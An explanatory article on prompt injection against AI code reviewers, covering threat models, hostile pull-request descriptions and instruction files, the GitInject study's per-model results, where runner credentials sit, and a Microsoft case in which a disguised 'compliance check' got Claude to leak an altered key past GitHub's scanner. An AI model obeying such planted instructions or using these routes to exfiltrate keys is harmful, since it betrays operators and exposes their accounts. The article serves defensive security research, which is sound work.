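# AI Review of Untrusted and Proprietary Code: How Prompt Injection Can Leak Secrets and Source Code

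## What an AI code reviewer protects, and from whom

Code review is the practice of having someone other than the author read a change to a program before the change goes in. The reviewer used to be a colleague, but is increasingly an AI code reviewer, which is a language model and supporting software that read code and return comments or a judgement. Companies and open-source projects use these reviewers to check changes from strangers, downloaded packages and private code from suppliers. A hostile author can write text in the code that the model mistakes for an instruction, and the reviewer often has access to keys and files that the author has no right to see. Even when the author is not hostile, the code may be secret, and reviewing it passes the code, or facts about it, to somebody else.

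AI code review is now common. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, offers an AI reviewer called Copilot code review. By March 2026 it had produced 60 million reviews and accounted for more than one in five code reviews on the site, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. More than 12,000 organisations ran it automatically on every pull request. A pull request is a proposed change to a code repository, together with its title, description, commits (the saved steps of the change) and discussion.

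In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied 1.02 million pull requests in 207 open-source projects that had moved from human review to language models and then to agents, which are models that fetch context and run tools on their own. After agents were introduced, they took part in 36% of pull requests in projects that adopted AI gradually, 76% in projects that adopted agents quickly, and 93% in projects that had already relied on language models. The sample includes only projects that adopted AI review, so these figures don't estimate the rate for open source as a whole.

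The code's author is often an AI tool too. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.83 million pull requests written by AI tools and found an AI review on 248,641 of them, or 8.8%. The count is a lower bound because it misses tools that leave no recognisable signature. The number of such pull requests rose from under a hundred in the first quarter of 2025 to roughly 80,000 in the third.

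### One pull request, from event to comment

When a stranger opens a pull request to fix a bug in a public project, that event can start a job. A project can set Copilot to review pull requests when they open and again after each new batch of commits. Otherwise, someone has to request the review.

Many teams build their own reviewer instead. The operator, the person or organisation that sets up the reviewer and writes its instructions, adds a workflow to the repository. A workflow is a file that defines which event starts an automated job and what the job may do. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026 about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub referred to Anthropic's ready-made component for Claude, 2,200 to OpenAI's for Codex and 1,600 to Google's for Gemini. Not every file sets up a reviewer, because teams also use these components to sort bug reports.

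The job runs on a machine called a runner, which is usually temporary. The runner fetches the repository with the stranger's changes merged in, then starts the model. It also holds at least one credential (a key, token or password that lets its holder act on a system), because the reviewer needs a token to post comments. In the set-ups that Isbarov and colleagues describe, the token can also write to the repository, and the model can run shell commands on the runner. A self-built reviewer also holds the secret key to the operator's account with the model's provider.

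The model then reads far more than the changed lines. In March 2026, GitHub rebuilt Copilot's reviewer as a tool-calling agent (*Copilot code review now runs on an agentic architecture*, 2026). According to GitHub's current documentation, the reviewer analyses the entire repository for context and can query a project's connected issue trackers, documentation and incident tools. It also loads instruction files from the branch under review. These are repository files, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that a coding agent loads as guidance from the project.

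Last, the reviewer posts its comments and, in many set-ups, a verdict on the code, such as approve, reject or a list of findings. By default, a Copilot approval does not count towards the approvals a project requires before merging, but administrators can now make it count like a teammate's. This feature is still in public preview.

For AI-written pull requests, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb measured a median of 1.2 minutes from opening to first AI review when different products wrote and reviewed the code, and 4.7 minutes when one product did both. So the model has probably read the text before any person has.

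### Instructions and data in one stream

The model receives the operator's instructions, the changed lines, the description, older comments and any files the agent opened as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model works on. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that models cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. A prompt injection attack exploits this by placing text in the material a model processes that makes the model follow an instruction its operator did not give.

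The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which mark the visitor's entry as data so that the database engine never interprets it as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a model only predicts the next token from the text so far, and that nothing in this process separates data from instructions. Training and labelling can lower the odds of an attack working, but David C doubts that anyone will fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection.

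NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts these attacks by who carries them out. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is a user who types hostile text into the system. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who never interacts with the model but controls something the system will read, such as a web page or a document. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it.

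A hostile pull request works like that CV, but has more places to put the line. The *Security* page of Nominal Code, a review tool, lists them: code comments, the descriptions that programmers write inside functions, text strings, earlier remarks in the discussion, and any other file the reviewer opens. Ordinary code contains a lot of English prose, so one more sentence does not look odd.

Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to ignore its maker's restrictions. Prompt injection puts the operator's own data at risk, but developers who confuse the two tend to think the problem only embarrasses the model's maker and doesn't concern them.

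### What there is to lose

Credentials are the most important asset to protect, because a stolen credential keeps working after the review ends, until it expires or someone revokes it. Other private repositories come next, if the reviewer's token gives access to them. The reviewed code is also an asset if it is not public.

The operator's instructions are easy to overlook as something to protect. NIST notes that companies can regard such prompts as commercial secrets, and cites research in which a small fixed set of questions recovered more than 60% of the prompts for certain models and datasets. A reviewer's instructions may also reveal which defects it looks for, and a code author who knows this can write code with defects it doesn't look for.

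An attack on the reviewer's verdict steals no secrets or source code. Isbarov and colleagues count such an attack as successful when the review misses a malicious change.

The computing budget also needs protection. GitHub estimates that the model cost of a Copilot review is $0.05 to $1 on the light setting and $0.25 to $5 on the default one, plus runner time. It normally charges the pull request's author for automatic reviews, but it bills the organisation when the author is a bot. Isbarov and colleagues call submissions meant to run up that bill "denial of wallet". This is the least serious of these harms, but it is hard to rule out because even a review that works correctly costs money.

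### Who might attack

Researchers study the outside contributor more than any other adversary. Isbarov and colleagues assume this person cannot change the project's main branch, holds no secrets and can only submit text through the public forms. Their study covers projects where a submission starts the AI reviewer without a maintainer's approval. Where a maintainer must approve each run, the project is exposed to the attack only if the maintainer approves.

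A supplier is identifiable, under contract and has money at stake in the verdict, so it is more likely to want a favourable review than to steal a key. A dependency's author, who writes a third-party package that the program relies on, doesn't need to open a pull request, because an employee brings the text in by adding or updating the package. An insider, or someone using a stolen insider account, starts with legitimate access and wants more.

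The last two adversaries need not write any code. One is the reviewing service, which receives the code and could keep it or lose it in a breach. The other is a client who may have the right to ask about the code but not to see it, such as a prospective buyer who wants to know whether a product is sound. The client is the user, so they can attack the reviewer directly and may not even need a trick. NIST observes that when a system is meant only to summarise a document, a user can sometimes extract the text simply by asking for it. A secure enclave, a hardware-isolated environment whose contents the machine's owner is not meant to read or alter, protects the code from the service more than from the client's questions.

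Code is untrusted when it may contain an attack on the reviewer, and proprietary when it must not leak. Incoming changes to a public project are untrusted but not proprietary. A company's internal code is proprietary, and the company usually assumes it can trust that code. A supplier's code is both untrusted and proprietary. Code reviewed for an outside client is also both, because its owner may try to sway the reviewer's answer and the client may try to learn too much about the code from that answer. The table uses these terms to set out the main threats.

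| Asset | Public project | Internal review | Supplier's code | Review for an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Outside contributor, dependency author | Dependency author, insider or stolen account | Supplier | Code's owner, client |
| Other private repositories | Outside contributor, dependency author | Dependency author, insider or stolen account | Supplier | Client |
| Reviewed code | None: already public | Dependency author, reviewing service | Reviewing service | Client, reviewing service |
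| Operator's instructions | Often public already | Insider or stolen account | Supplier | Code's owner, client |
| Verdict | Outside contributor, dependency author | Insider or stolen account, dependency author | Supplier | Code's owner |
| Computing budget | Outside contributor | Insider or stolen account | Supplier | Client |

### Three conditions for theft

According to Willison, an injected instruction can steal data only when an AI system has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". In a 2025 example, a connector that let models work with GitHub provided all three. It could open private repositories, read public issues that anyone can file, and create pull requests that carried the private contents out.

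Automated review of a public project can meet all three conditions with an ordinary setup. The pull request is the untrusted content. The token on the runner and anything it gives access to are the private data. The review comment is the exit channel, because anyone, including the attacker, can read it. An exit channel is any output of the reviewer that an attacker can observe, such as a comment, log, commit or network request. Exfiltration is the theft of secret data by moving it to a place where the attacker can read it.

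In *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, Willison maintains that the only reliable remedy is to remove one of the three elements: private data, untrusted content, or a way to send data out. He says the last is generally the easiest to remove. A later design guideline, the Rule of Two, also builds on the idea of removing one element. But a public reviewer has to post visible comments to be useful, and it has to read untrusted content, so the private data is the only element left to remove.

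David C relays a rule that supports the same conclusion: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger may read the public code and comment on it, so an AI reviewer reading the stranger's text should be able to do only those two things.

None of this protects the verdict. An attacker can corrupt the verdict using only the untrusted content, even if the reviewer has no access to secrets and its only output is the review.

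### Does it matter inside a company?

A company whose repositories are all private might conclude that prompt injection in code review is a problem only for open source. Tim Kellogg argued something close to that in *LLMs Are Not Security Mitigations* (2025). Most of the article is about applications that generate database queries and have a model check each one before running it. Kellogg considers this check worthless as a security barrier, because an attacker who can influence the input can also get the checking model to report no issues. But he exempts review during development, where he thinks prompt injection is nothing to worry about because the threat model generally doesn't include employees who mean to harm the company.

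The argument relies on trusting people, but the danger is in the text the reviewer reads. An employee can open a pull request in good faith even when much of that text comes from somebody else. GitHub (2026) lets companies add set-up steps that install dependencies on the runner before a Copilot review, which puts strangers' files within the agent's reach. Copilot skips dependency lists such as package.json, so it will not comment on the line that adds a new package.

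In August 2026 Willison discussed a test that Anthropic had commissioned of its coding agent, Claude Code. None of 720 injection attempts worked against three of Anthropic's models running in the agent's automatic mode. This result is hard to reconcile with Kellogg's claim that a competent attacker will always get past a reviewing model. Willison was impressed but wanted more independent confirmation. He doubted that the protections could handle a package whose testing instructions send the agent to fetch another package, which then steals the data, because those instructions would look like normal set-up advice. He had not tested this scenario, which threatens a reviewer that can run commands much more than one that can only read.

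An attacker may also be using an employee's stolen account. That account can already read a good deal of private code, but prompt injection could also expose repositories that only the reviewer's token can open. And where a Copilot approval satisfies the merging rule, an attacker who uses injection to get that approval could avoid having a colleague review the change.

The author may also be a bot. In August 2026 GitHub (2026) extended automatic Copilot review to pull requests by bots, including its own coding agent. Kellogg's argument against the query checker applies here almost unchanged, because an attacker who does not write the code can still influence the prompt of the model that does, through any number of layers. Kellogg was discussing running applications, but a company whose coding agents work from customers' bug reports has the same path from attacker to prompt in its development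 process.

Kellogg's broader advice to begin with a threat model is sound, but his assumption about employees fails, at least for a company that installs outside packages or lets agents write code. A better reason for calm inside a company is that stolen data is harder to get out. An attacker who poisons a package cannot read comments in a private repository, so they need the runner to contact an outside server. Since July 2026, GitHub has run Copilot reviews behind a firewall by default, which restricts such contact. The firewall does not cover self-hosted runners, which a company supplies itself and may well keep inside its own network.

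## How text in a repository becomes an instruction

The model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, but the software around it, often called the harness, labels parts of that sequence as the operator's standing instructions, a user's message or the output of a tool. Developers train chat models to give the operator's instructions the most weight, so the label on a sentence affects whether the model obeys it but doesn't fully determine it.

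An attacker can choose the slot only indirectly, by choosing where in the repository to write, because the harness assigns slots by location.

### The ways in

Some text reaches the model because the workflow pastes it into the prompt. Microsoft (2026) describes this as the usual pattern for AI agents on GitHub, regardless of vendor. Other text reaches the model later, when the agent opens a file, reads the project's history or fetches a web page. In many tools, the harness loads instruction files at start-up, before the review begins.

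| Entry point | Who can write it | How it reaches the model | Authority it usually gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and description | Anyone who can open a pull request | The workflow pastes it in, or the agent looks it up | A user's message |
| Comments that the web page does not display | Anyone who can write a description | Along with the visible text | Same as the visible text |
| Code comments and text strings | Author of the code | In the changed lines, or when the agent opens the file | Material under review |
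| File names | Author of the change | In the list of changes and in folder listings | Material under review |
| Commit messages | Author of the commits | The workflow pastes them in, or the agent reads the history | A user's message or tool output |
| Documentation | Contributors, past and present | The agent opens it | Tool output |
| Dependencies | Authors of the packages | The agent opens the installed files | Tool output |
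| Fetched web pages | The site's owner, or anyone who can post there | The agent's web tool | Tool output |
| Instruction files | Anyone who can add a file to the branch the harness reads | The harness loads them at start-up | The operator's guidance |

Titles and descriptions are the easiest to abuse, because writing one takes only a free account. In *PromptPwnd*, a December 2025 report for the security company Aikido, Daelman found workflows that pasted issue titles (an issue is a bug report or request), pull request descriptions or commit messages straight into prompts. At least five Fortune 500 companies had the problem, as did Google's repository for Gemini CLI, its command-line coding agent. A workflow there used the model to sort issues and passed the reporter's text through environment variables, a standard precaution that stops the shell from running the text as a command. The model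 still followed the text. Daelman tested this on a private copy with dummy credentials, using a message that posed as an addition to GEMINI.md, the instruction file for Google's agent. Google fixed the workflow within four days of hearing about the problem.

Keeping the description out of the prompt doesn't help much if the agent can look it up. Daelman reports that when an operator lets any user trigger Anthropic's component, an attacker can almost always extract a privileged token, even if Claude gathers the hostile text with its own tools.

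Anthropic's and OpenAI's GitHub components run by default only for users with write access to the repository, according to the companies' security pages. An operator can switch this check off. A trusted team member can also trigger a review of text written by a stranger, for example by adding a label to the stranger's work.

The team member may look at the request first and still miss the attack. Descriptions can contain HTML comments, which the web page doesn't display but the model reads with the rest of the text. Anthropic's component removes HTML comments, invisible characters, image alt text and hidden attributes. Anthropic warns that new ways around this may emerge and recommends reading the raw text of outside contributions before Claude processes them.

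An attacker doesn't need to hide instructions placed in commit messages. A pull request can contain many commits, and OpenAI notes that people often overlook the individual messages, though Codex may read them. OpenAI also lists screenshots as a possible source of injected instructions. File names get less attention. A contributor can choose them freely and the reviewer sees them in every list of changed files, but they leave little room for an attacker's text, and Isbarov and colleagues did not test them in GitInject.

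Documentation is a difficult case because much of it is legitimate instructions, such as how to run the tests. Isbarov and colleagues also count code comments in third-party dependencies, and web pages that the agent fetches for research, as untrusted input. The repository's owner may never have read those comments or pages.

A dependency can also put its text in a file that a coding agent reads as instructions. NVIDIA's security testers found that a malicious package could inject instructions into Codex this way, through AGENTS.md. The package has to run code on the machine to do this, so the attacker has already broken in, but the planted file also lets the attacker influence whatever Codex does next.

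### Comments that ask for insecure code

Programmers often use code comments to ask each other to finish or fix something. In *Hidden in the Comments*, Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026) tested what coding models do when such a comment asks for something insecure. They gave 700 unfinished pieces of small web applications to each of ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Every piece contained a comment that plainly asked for a feature with a security hole. A completion counted as vulnerable if any of five automated detectors found a weakness of medium severity or worse.

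Depending on the model, 77.4% to 92.3% of the completions were vulnerable, compared with 1.7% to 5.1% in the benign condition, which used 700 ordinary Python tasks with harmless comments. Model size made no clear difference within this group. In three pairs that each matched a base model with its instruction-trained sibling, the trained model's rate was 2.7 to 8.1 percentage points lower. Because one detector searched for patterns that might overlap with the weaknesses requested in the comments, Munir and colleagues recalculated the rates without it. The rates fell to roughly 62% to 79% for eight models and 46% to 54% for the other two, still far above those in the benign condition.

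These figures are not success rates for prompt injection, because the test prompt told each model to complete every part of the code marked with a "TODO" comment. The operator had therefore told the model to act on the comment, whereas in prompt injection the model follows an instruction that the operator did not give. Munir and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a case in which a developer makes a harmless request and a separate, untrusted file contains a hostile instruction.

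The two conditions also used different tasks. In every attack task, a visitor's input reached a sensitive operation such as a database query, while most of the benign tasks offered little opportunity to write a vulnerability. Some of the gap must therefore come from the tasks themselves. Measuring the comment's own effect would require changing only the comment in otherwise identical code.

The study is also limited as evidence about code review because it tested code writing. A model looking for faults might flag a comment that a code-writing model would follow. In the test closest to review, Phi-3, a small language model, judged the finished code. It missed 29% to 32% of the completions that the detectors had flagged, depending on how the researchers counted.

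The tested models are also much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Munir and colleagues give one example from outside the test set, in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused a direct request for an insecure feature in July 2026, then wrote it when the same request came as a "TODO" comment. One example can't establish a rate, but it suggests that small models aren't the only ones that treat comments as work to be done. This matters most for reviewers that also write fixes, because they perform the task that the study tested.

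### From the developer's editor to the stranger's branch

Maintainers write instruction files for agents to follow. The files cover how to run the tests, which style to use and what to leave alone, and a tool that treated them only as data would defeat their purpose.

Isbarov and colleagues recount how researchers attacked coding assistants through rule files in 2025. In March, Karliner described the Rules File Backdoor, which uses invisible characters to hide instructions in the rule files of Cursor and GitHub Copilot, so a person who checks the file doesn't see them. In September, Liu and colleagues released AIShellJack, a test framework that places 314 attack texts in rule files from a public collection. These attacks got Copilot and Cursor to run malicious commands up to 84% of the time. In both cases, the project has already adopted the poisoned file, and a developer is at the keyboard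 while the assistant works.

In GitInject, the attacker needs neither condition, because the instruction file is added in the same pull request that is under review. According to GitHub's documentation, an ordinary pull request workflow by default fetches the merge commit, which is the main branch with the attacker's changes merged in. The coding agent starts in the folder containing this code, finds a CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md, and loads it. Anthropic's component included an instruction for the model to "always read and follow" CLAUDE.md. The attacker's file becomes part of the reviewer's instructions before anyone has approved the pull request.

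When a pull request comes from a fork, an outsider's own copy of the repository, GitHub usually gives the job a read-only token and withholds other secrets. This protection was designed to limit the harm from hostile code, but an instruction file contains ordinary sentences. An agent that obeys them uses whatever powers the operator gave it.

### Two routes, nine models

GitInject is a program that creates a fresh public repository on GitHub, installs a real workflow, submits the hostile text and lets GitHub run the job. It then records the outcome and deletes the repository. Isbarov and colleagues chose live runs because simulated tests missed most of the attacks that worked on real runners. They tried eleven attacks on five workflows with agents from four providers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent. Not every attack applies to every workflow,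 so they tested 23 combinations, running each one five times per model tested. Of the 23, 15 succeeded with at least one model.

To detect theft, the program looked for the stolen data in GitHub's records. A corrupted review leaves no such trace, so a language model judged whether the review had missed the planted flaw, and the researchers checked every judgement by hand. They used the vendors' published GitHub workflows unchanged, except for Google's, where they switched to a trigger that gives the job the project's secrets even when the pull request comes from a fork. Google documents this option with a security warning.

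The table below shows how many attacks worked against each model. It leaves out the tests on Cline and the attack that only increases the operator's bill. Each attack either worked in all five runs or failed in all five.

| Model | Text in a description or issue | Instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
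| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

To isolate the effect of the route, Isbarov and colleagues compared pairs of attacks with the same model, workflow and goal, one delivered in the description and the other in an instruction file. Both file attacks succeeded against seven models, which gives fourteen pairs. In ten pairs, only the file attack worked. In the other four, both attacks worked. GPT-4o mini followed the injected instructions in every attack, and the description also caused the two Gemini Flash models to miss the planted flaw.

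The cleanest comparison comes from the Gemini tests. In all five runs on all three Gemini models, an instruction to recover the operator's account key failed when it came in the description and worked when it was in GEMINI.md. The pairs that target the review's judgement match less exactly because the two routes used different cover stories, so wording could explain some of the difference. A further check makes this less likely. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite two attacks ten times for each route and tried every version once on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All twenty file versions succeeded and all twenty description versions failed.

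Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both file attacks, so the model matters as well as the route. Isbarov and colleagues argue that once the harness has loaded a stranger's file as guidance, the model cannot tell it from one that the owner wrote. If that is right, these two models probably refused because of the content of the instructions. No honest owner would ask a reviewer to publish a credential, so that request is easy to recognize as an attack. A request to ignore some kinds of finding is much harder to recognize, because honest owners make such requests too. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for its hosted reviewer, recommends that projects list the paths and categories on which Claude should report nothing.

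The study does not show that newer models have solved the problem. The two models that resisted were the newest tested from Anthropic and OpenAI, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Google model tested, followed the instructions in both files. Isbarov and colleagues cannot say whether capability, training or the system prompt explains the resistance, and they consider two attacks per model too few to show a trend.

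### Other platforms, and what five runs can show

Isbarov and colleagues repeated two of the Claude attacks on GitLab, a rival to GitHub, and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. They wrote the workflows for both platforms themselves, so the results don't apply to GitLab Duo, GitLab's own AI product. Both attacks succeeded in five of five runs on all three platforms when they came in the instruction file. When they came in the description on GitHub and GitLab, they failed every time.

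On Hugging Face, by contrast, a description made the agent leak the token in five of five runs and corrupted the review in one of five. The researchers suspect that this agent gives a description the same authority as the operator's guidance, but they did not inspect the agent to confirm this. A project on such a platform gains nothing from protecting only its instruction files.

The one-in-five result also shows that an attack can work only some of the time, and five runs can easily miss such an attack. If an attack succeeds 20% of the time, the chance that all five runs fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

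Isbarov and colleagues express this uncertainty with a 95% Wilson score interval, a standard way to estimate a rate from a small number of trials. When none of *n* runs succeeds, the top of the interval is

z² / (n + z²)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With five runs this is 3.84 / 8.84, or 43.4%. If the true rate were that high, five failures in a row would still happen about 6% of the time. By the same calculation, five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as 56.6%. Getting the upper limit for a failed attack down to 5% would take 73 runs without a success.

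This uncertainty weakens the reassuring results more than the alarming ones. An attack that works 57% of the time is still serious. But a model that is fooled only 10% of the time offers weak protection if the attacker can keep opening pull requests, because ten independent tries have a 65% chance of at least one success. The zeros for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 are encouraging, but they don't show that either model is safe.

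The evidence for a difference between the routes is stronger. Ten pairs each had five successes in ten runs, all on the file's side. If the route made no difference, the chance of a pair with five successes splitting that way would be 1 in 252.

### Which branch do the instructions come from?

The obvious fix is to load instruction files only from the base branch, which the change would merge into, and not from the head branch, which contains the proposed changes. Vendors have not agreed on this, and GitHub recently moved toward loading the files from the head branch.

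Anthropic has partly adopted this repair. In early versions of its GitHub component, a pull request could include its own .mcp.json, a settings file that connects the agent to outside tools, and thereby run code on the runner. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-47751*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, version 1.0.74 fixed this by restoring that file and the .claude folder from the base branch before the agent starts. The list of restored files came to include the CLAUDE.md in the repository's top folder. In April 2026, an outside contributor, mahangu (2026), pointed out that Claude Code also loads CLAUDE.md files from subfolders, which the list did not cover. The contributor's proposed fix was still open in mid-May.

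It is unclear whether the GitInject tests on Claude came before the top-folder repair. Isbarov and colleagues reported their findings to the vendors and warn that any of the results may have changed since. They also doubt that a list of file names can keep up with the set of trusted files. During their study, that set grew to include custom commands for Gemini CLI and custom tools for Anthropic's component. They did not test either as an attack route. Anthropic also offers a more basic version of its component that restores nothing.

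Until April 2026, Gemini CLI automatically trusted the folder it was working in during unattended runs and loaded configuration and environment variables from it, according to OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g*. Google then changed the default, but it is uncertain whether the new setting also blocks a stranger's GEMINI.md.

OpenAI leaves this risk largely to operators to manage. On its security page, OpenAI tells them to treat an AGENTS.md from a pull request as untrusted input. But the sample review workflow in OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* fetches the merge commit, including any AGENTS.md in the pull request. The workflow also reads the operator's review prompt from a file in that commit, so a pull request that edits the file could apparently rewrite the prompt. The main protection is then the default limit on who can start the job.

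The choice of branch matters even more when a hosted reviewer gives a file top priority. Anthropic's reviewer inserts a project's REVIEW.md into the system prompt of every agent in the review, where it overrides the default guidance.

Copilot code review used to read its instructions from the base branch. On 17 July 2026 GitHub switched it to the head branch, so that teams could try out new instructions without merging them first. The change covers AGENTS.md, Copilot's own instruction files and agent skills, which are packaged instructions for particular tasks. GitHub's current documentation confirms the new rule, although its pages for Enterprise Cloud customers still described the old one in late July. The documentation's example is a feature branch merging into main, which poses little risk when a colleague wrote the branch. But the new rule means a pull request can contain the instructions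 for its own review, and GitHub's firewall does not block an instruction to overlook a flaw. Isbarov and colleagues did not test Copilot, so their results do not show how well it resists prompt injection.

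## What a misled reviewer can reach

An instruction hidden in a pull request can only exploit the access that the review job already has, so the same instruction may do nothing in one project and expose the release keys in another. The operator determines most of that access, often without noticing, when choosing which event starts the job and which tools and credentials the agent gets.

### Where the credentials sit

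GitHub makes a new token for every job. The token normally works only on the repository that started the job and expires when the job ends. Most review jobs begin with GitHub's checkout component, which downloads the code. Isbarov and colleagues point out that, unless the operator turns this off, the component also saves the token in the repository's local configuration file, in the hidden .git folder, so that later steps can use Git without logging in again. The token is stored in base64, an encoding anyone can reverse, so an agent that can read everything in its working folder can recover it.

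In the Codex workflow, Codex ran in a sandbox, which limits what a program can access. The sandbox still let it read the .git folder, and GPT-4o mini copied the live token from there into a public comment. The sandbox or network restrictions had blocked three simpler attempts.

Other credentials are in environment variables, the named values that a program receives when it starts. Operators usually supply the model provider's key this way. A program passes its environment variables to every program it starts, unless it removes them first. Gemini CLI removes its key from the environment it passes to shell commands, but the key stays in its own environment. On the runner, a command could read the environment of the program that started it, and the attack through GEMINI.md recovered the key that way.

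The same attack found a GitHub token in the runner's temporary folder, although Google's workflow had configured the checkout component not to keep one. Something else in the job had apparently left a copy. An operator who stops one component from storing a credential can't assume that the runner has no other copy.

A runner may also hold cloud credentials, package-publishing tokens and keys for outside services, all of which Microsoft lists among the things a workflow can receive. A reviewer rarely needs any of them, but teams often add an AI step to a job that already builds or publishes something.

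| Place | Credential usually there | What it opens | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository's local configuration | The job's GitHub token | The repository under review | When the job ends |
| Environment variables | The model provider's key, sometimes cloud or publishing keys | The operator's accounts | When it expires or someone revokes it |
| Files on the runner | Copies of the job's token, logins left by earlier steps | Depends on the step | Depends on the credential |
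| Settings of the agent's GitHub tools | A personal or app token that the operator added | Other private repositories | When it expires or someone revokes it |

The last row gets the least attention, perhaps because the token doesn't look like part of the review. In one GitInject test, anyone who could comment on an issue could start Cline's agent, which had unrestricted tools. With GPT-4o mini, a hostile issue got the agent to list the owner's private repositories in a public reply in all five runs. The attacker got only names, though a name can reveal an unannounced product or customer. The same attack failed on the Claude and Gemini workflows for sorting issues.

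An attacker can also spend the operator's money without stealing the key. Isbarov and colleagues measured $1.11 in model charges for a pull request written to make Claude Opus 4.7 do extra work, and $0.32 when the model refused to do it. They project that a hundred such pull requests would cost $32 to $111, before any account limits take effect.

### The event that starts the job

A workflow that reviews pull requests can run on either of two GitHub events, `pull_request` or `pull_request_target`. With `pull_request`, GitHub runs the job on the proposed merge and, for forks of public projects, normally gives it a read-only token and no other secrets. With `pull_request_target`, GitHub uses the project's own copy of the workflow and gives the job the project's secrets and often a token with write access. This event suits tasks such as labelling a stranger's pull request, which need write access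 but not the stranger's code.

A pull_request_target workflow is a trusted job, so if it checks out code from a fork and runs it, that code can steal secrets or change the repository. GitHub calls this a "pwn request." GitHub's Agentic Workflows, a tool that turns plain-English instructions into jobs for coding agents, warns operators who use the pull_request_target event without turning off the checkout. In strict mode, it refuses to build the workflow.

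The safer event, pull_request, is hard to use with an AI reviewer. The reviewer needs the provider's key to call the model and a token with write access to post comments, and pull_request provides neither when the change comes from a fork of a public project. An operator who wants every stranger's change reviewed automatically therefore has a strong reason to pick pull_request_target. Isbarov and colleagues call it the natural configuration for such projects, and they replaced the trigger in Google's workflow with it.

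Their Claude and Codex review tests ran on pull_request. They argue that this event is weak protection when the agent follows a stranger's instructions. That holds for a branch inside the repository, where the job gets its secrets as usual. The argument seems weaker for a fork of a public project, where the reviewer would normally have no key for calling the model, and a stolen token could only read what is already public. The Claude and Codex results apply most directly to jobs whose operators have found a way to supply the credentials.

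Issues and comments have no equivalent of the safer event. A job that starts when someone opens an issue can receive the project's secrets, and on a public repository anyone can open one. Anthropic's sample workflow for sorting issues switches off the component's write-access check because it is meant to handle reports from strangers. Leaving the check on is safer but not foolproof, since the security researcher RyotaK found a flaw in the check itself.

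GitHub's rules can also stop an attack that otherwise works. Isbarov and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suggest attacks on a workflow in which Claude repairs failed tests. The model proposed a pull request with a failing test that would print instructions in its error message, which the repair agent would read in the job's log. When the researchers tried this from the repository owner's account, the agent moved a release tag to unreviewed code in all five runs, so anyone relying on that tag would have received the attacker's version. The attack failed from an outside fork because the workflow started only if GitHub's event record named a pull request, and GitHub leaves that field empty for forks. The researchers excluded the attack from their results because it requires an attacker who can already push to the repository.

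### A sandbox around one tool

Anthropic had anticipated that a stranger might get Claude to run a command on the runner. When an operator lets people without write access trigger Anthropic's GitHub component, the component runs shell commands in a sandbox and removes secrets from the commands' environment. Microsoft's security researchers found that this protection covered the shell but not the tool Claude uses to read files.

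The file reader ran inside the main Claude Code process, which still had all its environment variables. Linux presents a running program's environment as a file, which the reader could open. In Microsoft's lab, a hostile instruction made Claude open that file and obtain the key to the operator's Anthropic account. Any other credential in the same environment would have been exposed too. The researchers had deliberately opened the workflow to users without write access, so the protection was active when the attack succeeded.

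Two other barriers failed. Claude would probably have refused a plain request to reveal a key, so the researchers presented the task as a routine compliance check. GitHub's scanner blanks out text that looks like a known type of credential, so they had Claude alter the key slightly before printing it, and the scanner missed it.

Microsoft reported the problem on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic released a fix on 5 May in Claude Code 2.1.128. The file reader now refuses to open files on a list of sensitive system files, which closes the route Microsoft found. The shell, by contrast, has a separate environment with no key in it. The file reader could still read a credential stored in a file that isn't on the list, and the earlier tests on GitHub's token show that credentials do end up in ordinary files.

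The Gemini key leaked through a similar gap. In both products, developers had removed a secret from the commands that the agent runs but left it in the agent's own process, where a tool could reach it. An operator who reads that shell commands run without secrets could easily conclude, wrongly, that the agent cannot leak any.

To find the gap, Microsoft's researchers first gave a leading AI model access to a runner and let it search for an hour without the source code, but it found nothing usable. They then gave the model the component's code, steered its analysis and tested variations until they had a working attack. Much of this code is public, so an outside attacker could do the same.

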